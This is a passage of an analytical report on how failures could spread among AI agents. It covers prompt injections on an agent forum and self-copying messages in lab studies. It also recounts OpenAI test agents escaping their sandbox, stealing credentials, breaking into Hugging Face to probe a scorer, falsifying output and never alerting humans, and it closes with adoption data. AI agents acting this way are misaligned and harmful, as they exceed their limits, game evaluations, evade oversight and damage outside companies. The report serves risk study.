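Nobody has measured this number on Moltbook. Holtz's figure of 0.07 replies per comment is a rough equivalent for conversation, and implies that each comment leads to a total of about 1.08 comments, counting itself (1/(1 − 0.07)). But an agent can obey a post without replying to it, and the public data don't show which agents read a post. The agents' indifference to Moltbook's own advice, such as "upvote good posts", is mildly reassuring, though a malicious post would be more cunningly written.

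Laboratory studies show that self-copying messages can spread between AI agents. In *Agent Smith* (2024), Xiangming Gu and colleagues simulated up to a million agents that chatted in random pairs. One doctored image, planted with a single agent, reached nearly all of them within about thirty rounds, but the agents all ran on one model, which is close to ideal for an attacker. In the same year, Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi made a message that copied itself between AI email assistants in a test. In *Agents of Chaos*, however, an OpenClaw agent resisted every attempt to make it send a self-spreading message.

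Malicious text was present on Moltbook. Li cites an analysis by the Simula Research Laboratory that found prompt injections in 2.6% of content. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a separate analysis that found language urging some action in 18.4% of posts, though much of that could be harmless advice. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) lists research that describes coordinated groups of agents and stolen access keys.

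There seems to be no publicly confirmed case of an instruction spreading from agent to agent on Moltbook. To confirm one, investigators would need records from several owners' computers showing each agent reading the text, obeying it and posting it again. Copies on the forum aren't enough, since a single spammer could post them all. A small outbreak could therefore have gone unnoticed, but one that took over tens of thousands of agents would have been hard to miss.

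OpenClaw's clearest security failure was the presence of malicious skills in its store. Xataka reports that the firm Koi Security checked 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Owners installed these themselves, so each bad skill could reach many computers directly from the store, without spreading between agents.

### What lowers the number

Because the three factors multiply, a moderate change to any of them can stop the spread. The table starts from the invented example above.

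| Change | Reproduction number |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 |
| A filter removes 70% of copies before agents read them | 0.72 |
| The text works on only one model, which a third of agents use | 0.8 |
| Half of the agents can read posts but not write them | 1.2 |
| Half of the agents can't write, and a filter removes 40% of copies | 0.72 |

Cohen and his co-authors also built a filter, which caught every self-copying message in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. At that rate, a forum with 43,000 posts a day, as Moltbook had at the end of January, would block about 650 harmless posts a day, which would be tolerable. But the tests used emails, not forum posts, and an attacker who knows the filter can keep rewriting the text until it gets through.

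Using a mix of models helps only if they have different weaknesses and none is too widely used. If 60% of the agents in the example used the vulnerable model, the number would still be 1.44.

Owners can also keep an agent that reads public text away from private accounts. This stops the agent from leaking its owner's passwords or carrying the text into email, where other people's agents might read it, but the text still spreads through the forum if the agent can post. Many people want OpenClaw because one agent can both read public text and use private accounts. The Register complained in a review of OpenClaw 2.0 that the protected environment for running untrusted code still wasn't on by default.

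### Disaster, toy or theatre

Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, called OpenClaw "a disaster waiting to happen" before Wiz published its findings. Roytburg (2026), in *Top AI leaders are begging people not to use Moltbook*, reports Marcus's fear of a "chatbot transmitted disease", in which an infected machine could expose any password its owner types. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, at first admired Moltbook as close to science fiction. After trying such agents on an isolated computer, he told people not to run them on their own computers.

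Marcus was right about the security of individual machines. The leak and the malicious skills were serious, and any such failure is worse when an agent has full access to its owner's accounts. The evidence for an epidemic is much weaker, because an epidemic requires agents to pass the infection on to other agents.

Others thought that Moltbook was mostly staged by people. MIT Technology Review called it "AI theater", and Wiz concluded that it was largely people running fleets of bots. The data favour this view for the posts that made Moltbook famous, but not for every post. Some agents clearly posted on their own schedule, though mostly without interacting with each other.

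Susan Schneider, whose Global Brain Argument concerns a network across the whole internet, told Nautilus that Moltbook was a "Tinkertoy case" of how wrong things could go, and she saw it as an example of the unforeseen group effects she and Kyle Kilian had predicted. That goes further than the data support, because the most striking behaviour came from people or from Moltbook's instructions, and the agents influenced each other very little.

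Her point about scale holds up better. She described Moltbook as a single closed platform that someone could shut off, and the 44-hour shutdown did stop all posting. She expects far more trouble when agents from rival companies interact across the internet. Even in February, though, shutting off Moltbook left the OpenClaw agents running on their owners' computers, many with access to email. A self-copying instruction that had already reached their inboxes could have kept spreading while the forum was down.

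## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents that it had meant to keep apart. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages, and about 700 joined a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI calls it the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Agents on Moltbook, by contrast, were free to work together but mostly ignored each other.

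The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which each agent has to use a known weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a secret string, the flag. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. It gave the agents 898 tasks. Its models have never solved 198 of them, some of which are probably impossible. These unsolved tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

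Agents that were stuck looked for other ways to pass. They found they could leave each other messages in a shared software store, and they exploited previously unknown flaws in the store to reach the internet.

### From the first alert to the disclosure

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator access to the software store. An alert led OpenAI's staff to the test, but they advised that it could continue |
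| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy traffic took the store down. OpenAI discovered the intrusion and rebuilt the store |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet and set up new message boards |
| 10 July | One agent found 14 exposed Hugging Face credentials and posted them for the others |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on 13 July |
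| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI revealed agents breaking into its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI linked its agents to the attack and told Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI made this public |

*How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, follows Hugging Face's own forensic account in dating the campaign from 9 July. The dates given for the campaign differ only in what counts as its start. The agents took over another company's system on 9 July, which they later used as a base, and got into Hugging Face itself on 11 July.

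Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on a Thursday, dates the detection of the attack to "earlier this week". The company cut off access on Monday 13 July, so it must have noticed the attack by then. OpenAI took another week to discover that the attackers were its own agents.

### The damage

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of the machines that process datasets at Hugging Face. They gained administrator-level access to a cluster of its computers, downloaded four private code repositories, and took keys to its cloud accounts and internal messaging. Bruce Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, repeats the company's finding that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently related to the test. Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models.

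Agents in a separate run at OpenAI on 19 July read 956 stored secrets, such as keys to internal systems. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data or its products.

The attack was a serious breach of one company but far from a systemic failure. Many firms download models from Hugging Face, so if the agents had altered a popular model, every firm that downloaded it could have had the same fault. One agent tried something similar inside OpenAI by replacing a trusted file in the software store, but OpenAI found no evidence that any other machine used the replacement.

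### What the messages added

OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and one from the safety research group Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), counts more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were far too long to read, so the investigators relied on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models used in the attack, to analyse them. They warn that this analysis contains errors and may be too lenient towards the attacking agents. At least 96 transcripts also contained output that the attacking agents had falsified, though only in small tests.

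The messages spread discoveries quickly. Early on 11 July, the agent that had found the credentials also found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server. A second agent confirmed that it worked, and hundreds of others stopped their other work to help. Within 12 hours, a third agent was running commands on Hugging Face's machines. Over 90% of the 533 agents that had already been on the board for at least four hours joined in.

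Agents also divided up the work. One long-running agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and nine of 30 agents that the investigators sampled at random had received work that traced back to it. The agents adopted words such as HOLD and VETO to avoid spoiling each other's work, with mixed success. One agent announced a risky step, allowed about 40 seconds for objections, and went ahead when none came.

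Some agents looked for others whose computing budgets were nearly gone and pressed them to run experiments that could ruin their own tasks. An agent stops running once it submits its answer, so it can't see how the scoring works. But an agent that agreed to experiment could arrange for information about the scoring to reach the others after it had stopped. An agent working alone could not have learned anything this way, however capable it was.

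Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% seemed to care most about the scorer and 30% about the solutions, though the investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI puts more weight on the search for solutions. The two motives are hard to separate because a record of someone else's attempt could help with both.

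### An obstacle that didn't exist

Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task, and they could have passed by submitting it. But they concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version had no such check, but hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around one, and broke into a company to do it.

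About 95% of the attacking agents ran on a single internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate. They had read the same paper and drawn the same wrong conclusion, so asking each other didn't help.

The agents did correct some other mistakes. When one predicted a wave of system resets from very little evidence, others soon showed it was wrong. Messages also occasionally prevented harm. When one agent asked the board about emailing a dataset's owner from a hacked account, another objected that this would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access), and the first dropped the idea. But no agent alerted a human, and the investigators found at most six that considered it.

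The board had 53 agents after three hours and 76 after six, so its growth slowed instead of accelerating as it would early in an epidemic. Many more arrived when OpenAI launched new batches of agents on 10 and 11 July. OpenAI ran at least tens of thousands of agents, and only a small percentage ever took part. Most of those that did came because they had an impossible task, which is closer to a common cause than to contagion. But the decision to attack Hugging Face did spread from agent to agent on the board.

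### What one agent could have done

A single agent could probably have done much of the attack. In May, an agent used an exposed Hugging Face credential while searching for a missing file, and on 9 July two agents separately broke out of their test machines. OpenAI also attributes the main chain of the break-in to one agent. The investigators give the group more credit, because different agents made the two main breakthroughs and others confirmed and shared them.

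Wijk and colleagues think that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached some of the group's milestones alone. They add that this is hard to know without more experiments and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction.

A made-up example shows why sharing could matter so much. Suppose a break-in takes three steps, and each agent has a 1% chance of working out any one of them. An agent on its own finds all three with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. If 700 agents work separately, the chance that at least one of them finds all three is still only about 0.07%. If they share what they find, each step needs only one discoverer, and the chance of success is

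(1 − 0.99⁷⁰⁰)³ ≈ 99.7%.

The real benefit was surely smaller, because agents that run on the same model tend to fail at the same step, and an agent that keeps trying for days has a better chance than one that tries once. To measure it, OpenAI would have to repeat the test in a secure environment, once with messages and once without, using the same total computing budget each time.

### Other breaches in 2026

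Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, Anadolu Agency reported. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. An attack can spread this way without cooperation between agents, because one agent can publish a package that many computers install.

OpenAI's agents had cooperated before July. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note asking others to upload it, and within two weeks agents were using each other's notes to reach the internet. They also used exposed Hugging Face credentials during that period, but OpenAI has found no link to the July attack. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that the earlier attackers had left behind six days before and used it to regain administrator access, so the two groups in effect cooperated.

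Wijk and colleagues report that other companies' agents have also used improvised message boards during incidents, so this kind of cooperation is not limited to one research model. Of these cases, only the Hugging Face attack is known to have involved hundreds of agents attacking an outside company together.

### Amodei's botnet

In September 2026, Dario Amodei claimed that in 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, such a swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet. For this to happen, the agents would have to break into a very large number of systems, find computers to run on and survive attempts to remove them, and defenders would have to be too slow to stop them.

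The Hugging Face attack is good evidence that the agents were skilled. In under 13 hours, they went from running code on one machine to controlling parts of several clusters. However, they used credentials that people had left in public, and Hugging Face is unusually exposed because its business involves processing files from strangers. An internet-wide botnet would need to exploit weaknesses in many different kinds of system. CrowdStrike sent its faulty file directly to computers set up to accept its updates, and the file still crashed less than 1% of Windows machines. But a botnet could do enormous damage without reaching most computers if it reached the ones that others depend on.

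Computing power is a bigger obstacle. Schneier asks how the incident differs from the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988. One difference is that the worm copied itself to each new machine, whereas OpenAI's models stayed on OpenAI's computers and sent commands to a small program at Hugging Face. Early on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, probably because something outside their control ended their runs. All eleven main coordinators had stopped by then, and the attack faded before Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

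To keep running after its owner decided to switch it off, a swarm would have to copy its model to stolen hardware or get access to a model through stolen accounts. Large models need expensive chips that ordinary home computers lack. But a few powerful machines could run the model and direct many simpler ones in a botnet, so the swarm might need to keep only one data centre's worth of hardware, or much less. A criminal group with its own hardware and a freely available model wouldn't have to steal either.

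The evidence on how persistent the agents were is mixed. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the attackers rebuilt their access whenever Hugging Face closed one route. At OpenAI, agents were back on the internet about three hours after the earliest run that Wijk and colleagues examined, even though the company had just rebuilt the software store. But the attack on Hugging Face ended when Hugging Face cancelled the agents' credentials on 13 July. Some agents assumed the lockout was a temporary fault and waited for service to return.

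OpenAI was slow to understand what the agents had done, taking 12 days from their first internet access on 8 July. Hugging Face responded fairly quickly and shut them out within about two and a half days of the break-in. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack code. The staff then switched to GLM-5.2, an open model that they could run themselves, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Thousands of organisations would have to respond to a botnet, and it could keep running on the systems of those that responded slowest.

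Amodei's claim also depends on agents having a motive to take over the internet. These agents were trying to pass a test, ExploitGym, and taking over the internet would be an unlikely way to do that. The main coordinator seems to have stopped pursuing Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between its systems and the programs that the test required them to attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". However, a person could give agents that goal, and OpenAI expects attackers to use groups of agents deliberately in the near term.

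The incident makes it quite believable that groups of agents could attack one company or several at once. It is much weaker evidence for an internet-wide takeover, and almost no evidence for the predicted date, because it doesn't show how long agents would need to find their own hardware or spread across very different systems. The outages of November 2026 don't support Amodei's case either, since most have ordinary explanations.

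### Reward and negligence

Two critics draw a more modest lesson from the attack. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, argues that the agents did what they were rewarded for and that security was lax. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade, a security researcher, calls the attack a case of negligence.

OpenAI's findings support Misra's point about rewards. OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved and found that they had sometimes been rewarded for cheating or for probing systems outside their task, and that both behaviors increased as training went on. It also found that some agents had learned to collaborate through improvised channels. This may explain why agents gave up their own chances in order to help others, which a reward for passing one's own task wouldn't explain by itself.

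Misra's account helps explain the behaviour but doesn't make it less dangerous. The agents' instructions told them to use only the intended weakness, and many noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was off limits. If training can teach a model to ignore such a limit when a task is hard, the same could happen in training for other work. A purchasing agent rewarded for getting flour at any price might learn to break into the mill's order book.

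There is also plenty of evidence of negligence. In May, an OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. Staff let the test continue after the alert in June. In July, the company resumed testing before incident responders understood that the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such missed warnings, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response.

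If negligence was the main cause, ordinary precautions would have prevented the attack, and other companies can take them. But other companies may be negligent too. OpenAI has a large security staff and knew it was testing agents' ability to hack, whereas a mill that gives a sales agent access to its accounts has neither advantage. Thousands of people had already given OpenClaw agents their passwords and connected them to a public forum.

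OpenAI's better answer is that agents in ordinary use have safeguards that these agents lacked. In its preliminary tests, the instructions and software used in its products made agents over 100 times less likely to break into systems outside their task. A separate model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones. OpenAI sells these products, so outside confirmation would be useful. The number of agents also matters, because a million agents with a hundredth of the risk would make as many attempts as 10,000 agents without the safeguards. The million would be harder to organise, though, since most would have different tasks and no shared place to communicate.

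Writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, calls the attack "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last one. Her worry is compatible with the charge of negligence, because a warning helps only if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had not acted on several before July.

The detailed accounts from OpenAI and the investigators date from August 2026 and leave important questions open. The investigators couldn't establish why so many agents stopped on 12 July, or whether the group would have found a way to fool the scorer if it had kept running. They also couldn't test whether the internal model would do the same again, because OpenAI had locked it away.

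## How many agents are deployed, and how many are connected

The roughly 1,200 agents in the July exchanges all belonged to OpenAI. A failure can spread from company to company only if agents with different owners interact, and nobody has a good count of how many do. Two better-known figures, the share of firms that use AI and the share that use agents, are easily mistaken for that count but don't measure it. The share using agents is relevant to common-cause failures, which don't require links between firms.

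### Firms that use AI

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a representative sample of businesses whether they use AI. The Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) puts the share that do at 17% to 20% between December 2025 and early May 2026. The share reached about 22% later in the summer, up from about 18% eight months earlier. Large firms adopt AI sooner, so the share is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census working paper, gives an unweighted share of 18% and a weighted share of 32% for the months around the end of 2025.

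Older figures aren't comparable because until November 2025 the bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and it now asks about any business function (Federal Reserve, 2026). Early in 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months. Some of the apparent doubling since then comes from the broader question.

A rise of four percentage points in eight months is half a point a month. Continuing at that rate for the 52 months from August 2026 to December 2030 would add 26 points, for a total of 48%. This projection is sensitive to small errors in the measured rise. If the true rise was three points, the total would be about 42%, and if it was five, about 55%. Firms' own forecasts have a mixed record even over six months. According to TechInformed's account of a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, firms in 2023 expected the share using AI to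 grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. Their forecast in late 2025 was about right.

Even if the 48% figure is correct, it isn't a forecast of how many agents firms will deploy or how many will be connected. A florist who asks a chatbot to write an email counts as a firm using AI. Connections also require an agent on both sides. Suppose every firm using AI had an agent able to deal with outsiders, and firms traded with each other at random. At 22% adoption, both firms would have such an agent in 4.8% of deals (0.22²). At 48%, both would in 23% of deals, so possible links would grow almost fivefold while adoption roughly doubled. But there would be no actual links between firms if every firm kept its agents away from outsiders.

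### Firms that use agents

The most useful survey on agents is *The state of AI in 2026* by the consultancy McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), which 1,719 people answered in May and June. Among respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in annual revenue, 40% said their organisation was scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among those at smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

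With 595 respondents from large organisations, random error would be about four points either way, so a 13-point rise is probably more than noise. But McKinsey's respondents aren't typical. Nearly nine in ten work for organisations that regularly use AI, about four times the Census share. The "smaller" group also includes companies with $900 million in revenue, so the 22% shouldn't be read as the share for small businesses in general.

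"Scaling" can also describe limited use. Agents were most common in IT departments, and even there only 12% of all respondents said their organisation had reached that stage. The survey defined agents as systems that can plan and carry out several steps of a workflow, which includes agents that sort internal support requests as well as agents that sign contracts.

The densest groups of agents are probably inside the AI companies. Anthropic has reported roughly 30,000 agents running at once on one internal platform. By mid-October, more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers were running at least four agents at once, and more than a tenth were running at least 16, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). But each of these groups has one owner, so it adds no links between organisations.

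### Agents that deal with other organisations' agents

Agents that use Google's Agent2Agent protocol can advertise themselves in an "agent card", a file at a standard web address. *We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) checked 36.1 million domains for that file and found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

This is the best public count of agents open to strangers, but it is surely too low. A company can give its card's address directly to a trading partner or list it in a private registry, and a search of public domains would miss the card in either case. The researchers also discarded files that lacked any of the eight fields in the protocol's current version. On the other hand, a card only advertises an agent, and some of the 310 agents may never have had a customer.

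Payments give a better idea of use. The most visible system is x402, a standard that lets a program pay automatically for data or computing in a digital currency tied to the dollar. Payments appear on a public blockchain, so outsiders can count them. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the first large independent count.

On Base, the main blockchain involved, they found 136.7 million payments worth $44.1 million over 280 days to June 2026.

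Most of those payments are weak evidence of demand. The intermediaries that process x402 payments cover the blockchain fees, so anyone can pay themselves a million times for almost nothing. Ling and colleagues traced the money into and out of each wallet. In 21% of payments, the money returned to the same wallet or circled inside a closed group. In another 64%, the payer and recipient belonged to one linked group of wallets, which might be a sham or a payment platform's internal bookkeeping. Only 15% went to someone outside the payer's known group.

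The value of the genuine trade is between $188,000 and $20.3 million. The lower figure includes only trade that demonstrably reached a service the researchers could name, while the upper figure includes all trade they couldn't prove was fictitious. Sellers had advertised 25,163 services on Base, but these led to only 811 distinct recipients, of which 249 had ever earned at least $10.

*The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between registration and use. By August 2026, people had registered 386,665 agent identities on public blockchains, but only 16,892 buyers made x402 payments on Base in the 30 days studied. Those payments averaged 5.5 cents and totaled about $21,000 a day.

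Companies with products to sell have also published counts. Noah Hodge of the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs covers three of them. The card company Visa adjusts its total downwards. Splunk's *The Agent Economy* repeats a claim by Coinbase, the cryptocurrency exchange that helped create x402. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* uses figures from the data firm Artemis.

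| Count of x402 payments | Period | Payments | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | September 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million |
| Jin and colleagues, Base only | 30 days, summer 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.64 million |
| Hodge, three blockchains | Since May 2025 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million |
| Visa, adjusted | Since May 2025 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million |
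| Coinbase, quoted by Splunk | First year | Over 169 million | Not given |
| Artemis, quoted by CryptoSlate | May 2026 | 2.9 million | $1.19 million |

The counts cover different periods and blockchains, but they all show tiny sums and no steady growth. In Artemis's data, the monthly value fell by 77% from its peak in November 2025.

None of these sources measures how many agents deal with other agents. Software without AI can make an x402 payment, and the recipient is often an ordinary data service. When a hospital's agent disputes a claim with an insurer's agent, the exchange leaves no trace on a blockchain. The number of agents connected across organisations is therefore unknown, and the part that outsiders can measure is very small. In that part, most of the money moves between a central operator and the wallets around it, and one intermediary dominates each blockchain. A fault at that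 intermediary could stop most payments on its blockchain at once, but a fault at one of the small wallets could spread to few others.

### How long a task an agent can finish

People who expect these numbers to rise quickly often point to METR's time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length is the time a skilled person would need. METR measures or estimates how long human experts take on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then has each model attempt the tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to task length. The 50% and 80% horizons are the task lengths at which the curve crosses those success rates.

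A model's 80% horizon is much shorter than its 50% horizon. If the odds of success halve whenever a task becomes twice as long, a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours has odds of 1 to 1 at 12 hours, 2 to 1 at six hours, and 4 to 1, or 80%, at three hours. It would reach 99% only on tasks that take a person about seven minutes or less. METR fits a separate curve for each model, so the real ratios vary, but a firm that lets an agent pay invoices unattended should care more about the 99% horizon than the 50% horizon.

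In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that the 50% horizon doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. In January 2026 she guessed that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier, and Cotra concluded that her guess had been much too low.

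She also warns against taking the 12 hours literally. The 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a factor of more than 12, which equals about 15 months of progress if horizons double every four months. METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of its 31 long tasks and estimated the rest. When it changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. In March METR (2026) described a fix to a modelling mistake that had lowered recent models' results by up to 20%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

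METR's newest results, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), add much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. In one test, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

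Extending the trend to 2030 gives very different answers depending on the doubling time. From 16 hours in April 2026, doubling every four months leads to about 260,000 hours by December 2030, or 130 working years. Doubling every seven months leads to about 4,100 hours, or two working years. A clerk can order flour in minutes, so firms could connect purchasing agents long before those agents could manage a two-year project.

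### A hundred steps at 99%

Sceptics reply that small errors add up. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and no one catches its errors, it completes 100 steps correctly with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

An agent that fails nearly two times in three isn't one that a firm would leave alone with its bank account.

The calculation assumes that nothing catches an error. Suppose instead that a check follows each step and catches a share *c* of errors, and that the agent redoes a step until it passes. With an error rate of *e* = 0.01, the chance that a wrong step gets through in the end is

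*e*(1 − *c*) / (1 − *ec*).

| Share of errors caught | 100 steps all correct | 1,000 steps all correct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | Under 0.01% |
| 50% | 60% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 90% | 36% |
| 99% | 99% | 90% |

A check that catches nine errors in ten makes a 1,000-step task about as reliable as a 100-step task without checks. Restarting the task can also work if there is a trustworthy test of the final result. An agent that succeeds 37% of the time has about a 90% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. Programmers often have such tests, which is one reason agents do so well at coding.

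Retrying is less useful when an agent deals with other firms. The agent can't take back a payment as easily as it can rerun a program, and a supplier may object to repeated attempts at the same order. Retrying with the same model may also produce the same mistake.

Still, the objection is much stronger against long projects than against networks. If each step has a 99% chance of success, a five-step task succeeds about 95% of the time, even without checks. A network could consist of millions of such short exchanges, and firms might accept a 5% failure rate even though it could cause many faults.

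### The case for slow spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) makes the best-known case that adoption will be slow. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the products companies build with those methods, and the adoption of those products by people and organisations. Factories gained little from electric motors until owners had rearranged their buildings and work around them, which took decades. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's economic effects to take decades too, with the longest delays where mistakes are dangerous. The delay could be longer still for links between firms, because both firms have to change and agree on who pays when the agents make mistakes.

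Evidence from real work gives them some support. The November update of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the company's two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, and 35% of its four-to-eight-hour tasks. In September, the company had reported that people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Results also depend heavily on the type of work, with agents succeeding 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

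Ramez Naam argues from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work, and that the gap is growing. He is clearly right that they greatly exaggerate. If we again assume that the odds of success halve when a task doubles in length, OpenAI's October figures imply a 50% horizon of two and a half to three hours, far below METR's 16 hours.

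On that curve, the March figures (23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones) imply a horizon of about 50 minutes. Growth from there to nearly three hours in seven months means doubling about every four months, as fast as on METR's benchmark. Naam's claim of slower growth is about the 80% horizon between June and October, so his claim and this estimate could both be true if agents are improving more on hard tasks than on easy ones. His 80% standard is more relevant to unattended work. OpenAI's staff may also have changed which tasks they give to agents, which would distort either calculation.

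Cost also limits deployment. About a fifth of the respondents in McKinsey's survey said operating costs had limited their use of AI. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, and the top tenth each used at least about $23,000 worth. Researchers were getting 5.7 eight-hour days of agent work per day. If that figure and the $2,400 describe the same typical researcher, eight hours of agent work cost about $420, which is more than most purchasing clerks earn in a day. A purchasing agent that runs only when flour is low would cost far less.

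Electricity could matter at a larger scale. If each agent used one kilowatt for chips and cooling, a million agents running around the clock would need a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The real figure could be much lower, since many agents can share a chip.

Finally, people may not let agents act on their own. CryptoSlate reports that agents can propose payments, but digital wallets often still ask a person to approve them. For a five-cent payment, the time spent approving it is worth more than the purchase.

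### The case for fast spread

An agent can often use a firm's existing website, whereas an electric motor required a new factory floor. Firms also don't have to build each link themselves. Splunk notes that the payment company Stripe added support for x402, a payment standard for agents, in February 2026, and that Cloudflare and Amazon's cloud business have built it into their networks. If such companies switched on agent connections by default, the number of reachable agents could jump within weeks. Common protocols make that easier, though payments don't have a single standard yet. Hodge lists four: one from Google, one from OpenAI and Stripe, one from Stripe and its partner Tempo, and x402.

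Falling prices would weaken the argument from cost. If the price of the same work halved every year, the $420 day would cost about $26 in late 2030. Users may also spend more as agents become more useful, as OpenAI's researchers did when their median spending rose by 62% in a single month. Most of McKinsey's respondents expect their organisations to invest more in AI, including many whose organisations have yet to profit from it.

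Competition could then lead more businesses to adopt agents. Fast replies won orders in Microsoft's simulated market, and once most mills answer through agents, the bakeries have a reason to get agents too.

AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) followed more than two months of access to the company's data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-defined tasks, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI and sees no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, though it isn't confident about that. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to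 trust METR's judgement. Even if models do improve faster, organisations such as banks won't necessarily accept instructions from agents they don't know.

### What each side expects by 2030

Among the faster forecasts, Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) predicts that "soon, millions of AI agents" from different organisations will negotiate and trade with one another. It gives no date, but "soon" in this field probably means by 2030. Naam describes influential forecasts in which, by 2027, agents can do tasks that take people years. If they are right, capability will stop being the limit well before 2030.

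Narayanan and Kapoor expect most of the change to come after 2030. Their argument is consistent with many agents being in use by 2030, especially in software, with people still controlling important decisions. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised by models' weakness on METR's open-ended tasks.

Neither side gives a number for links between organisations, but the count of agent cards indicates how much growth would be needed. For one domain in 100 to have a public card, the number of cards would have to grow from 310 to about 361,000. Starting in November 2026, it would have to double roughly every five months to reach that level by the end of 2030. Software has sometimes spread that fast, and a few large web hosts could produce most of the growth by giving every customer a card. But that many cards would still not make a hyperconnected network. The blockchain registries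 already hold more than 361,000 identities, and most of their owners seem to have bought nothing.

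## Proposals to stop failures from spreading

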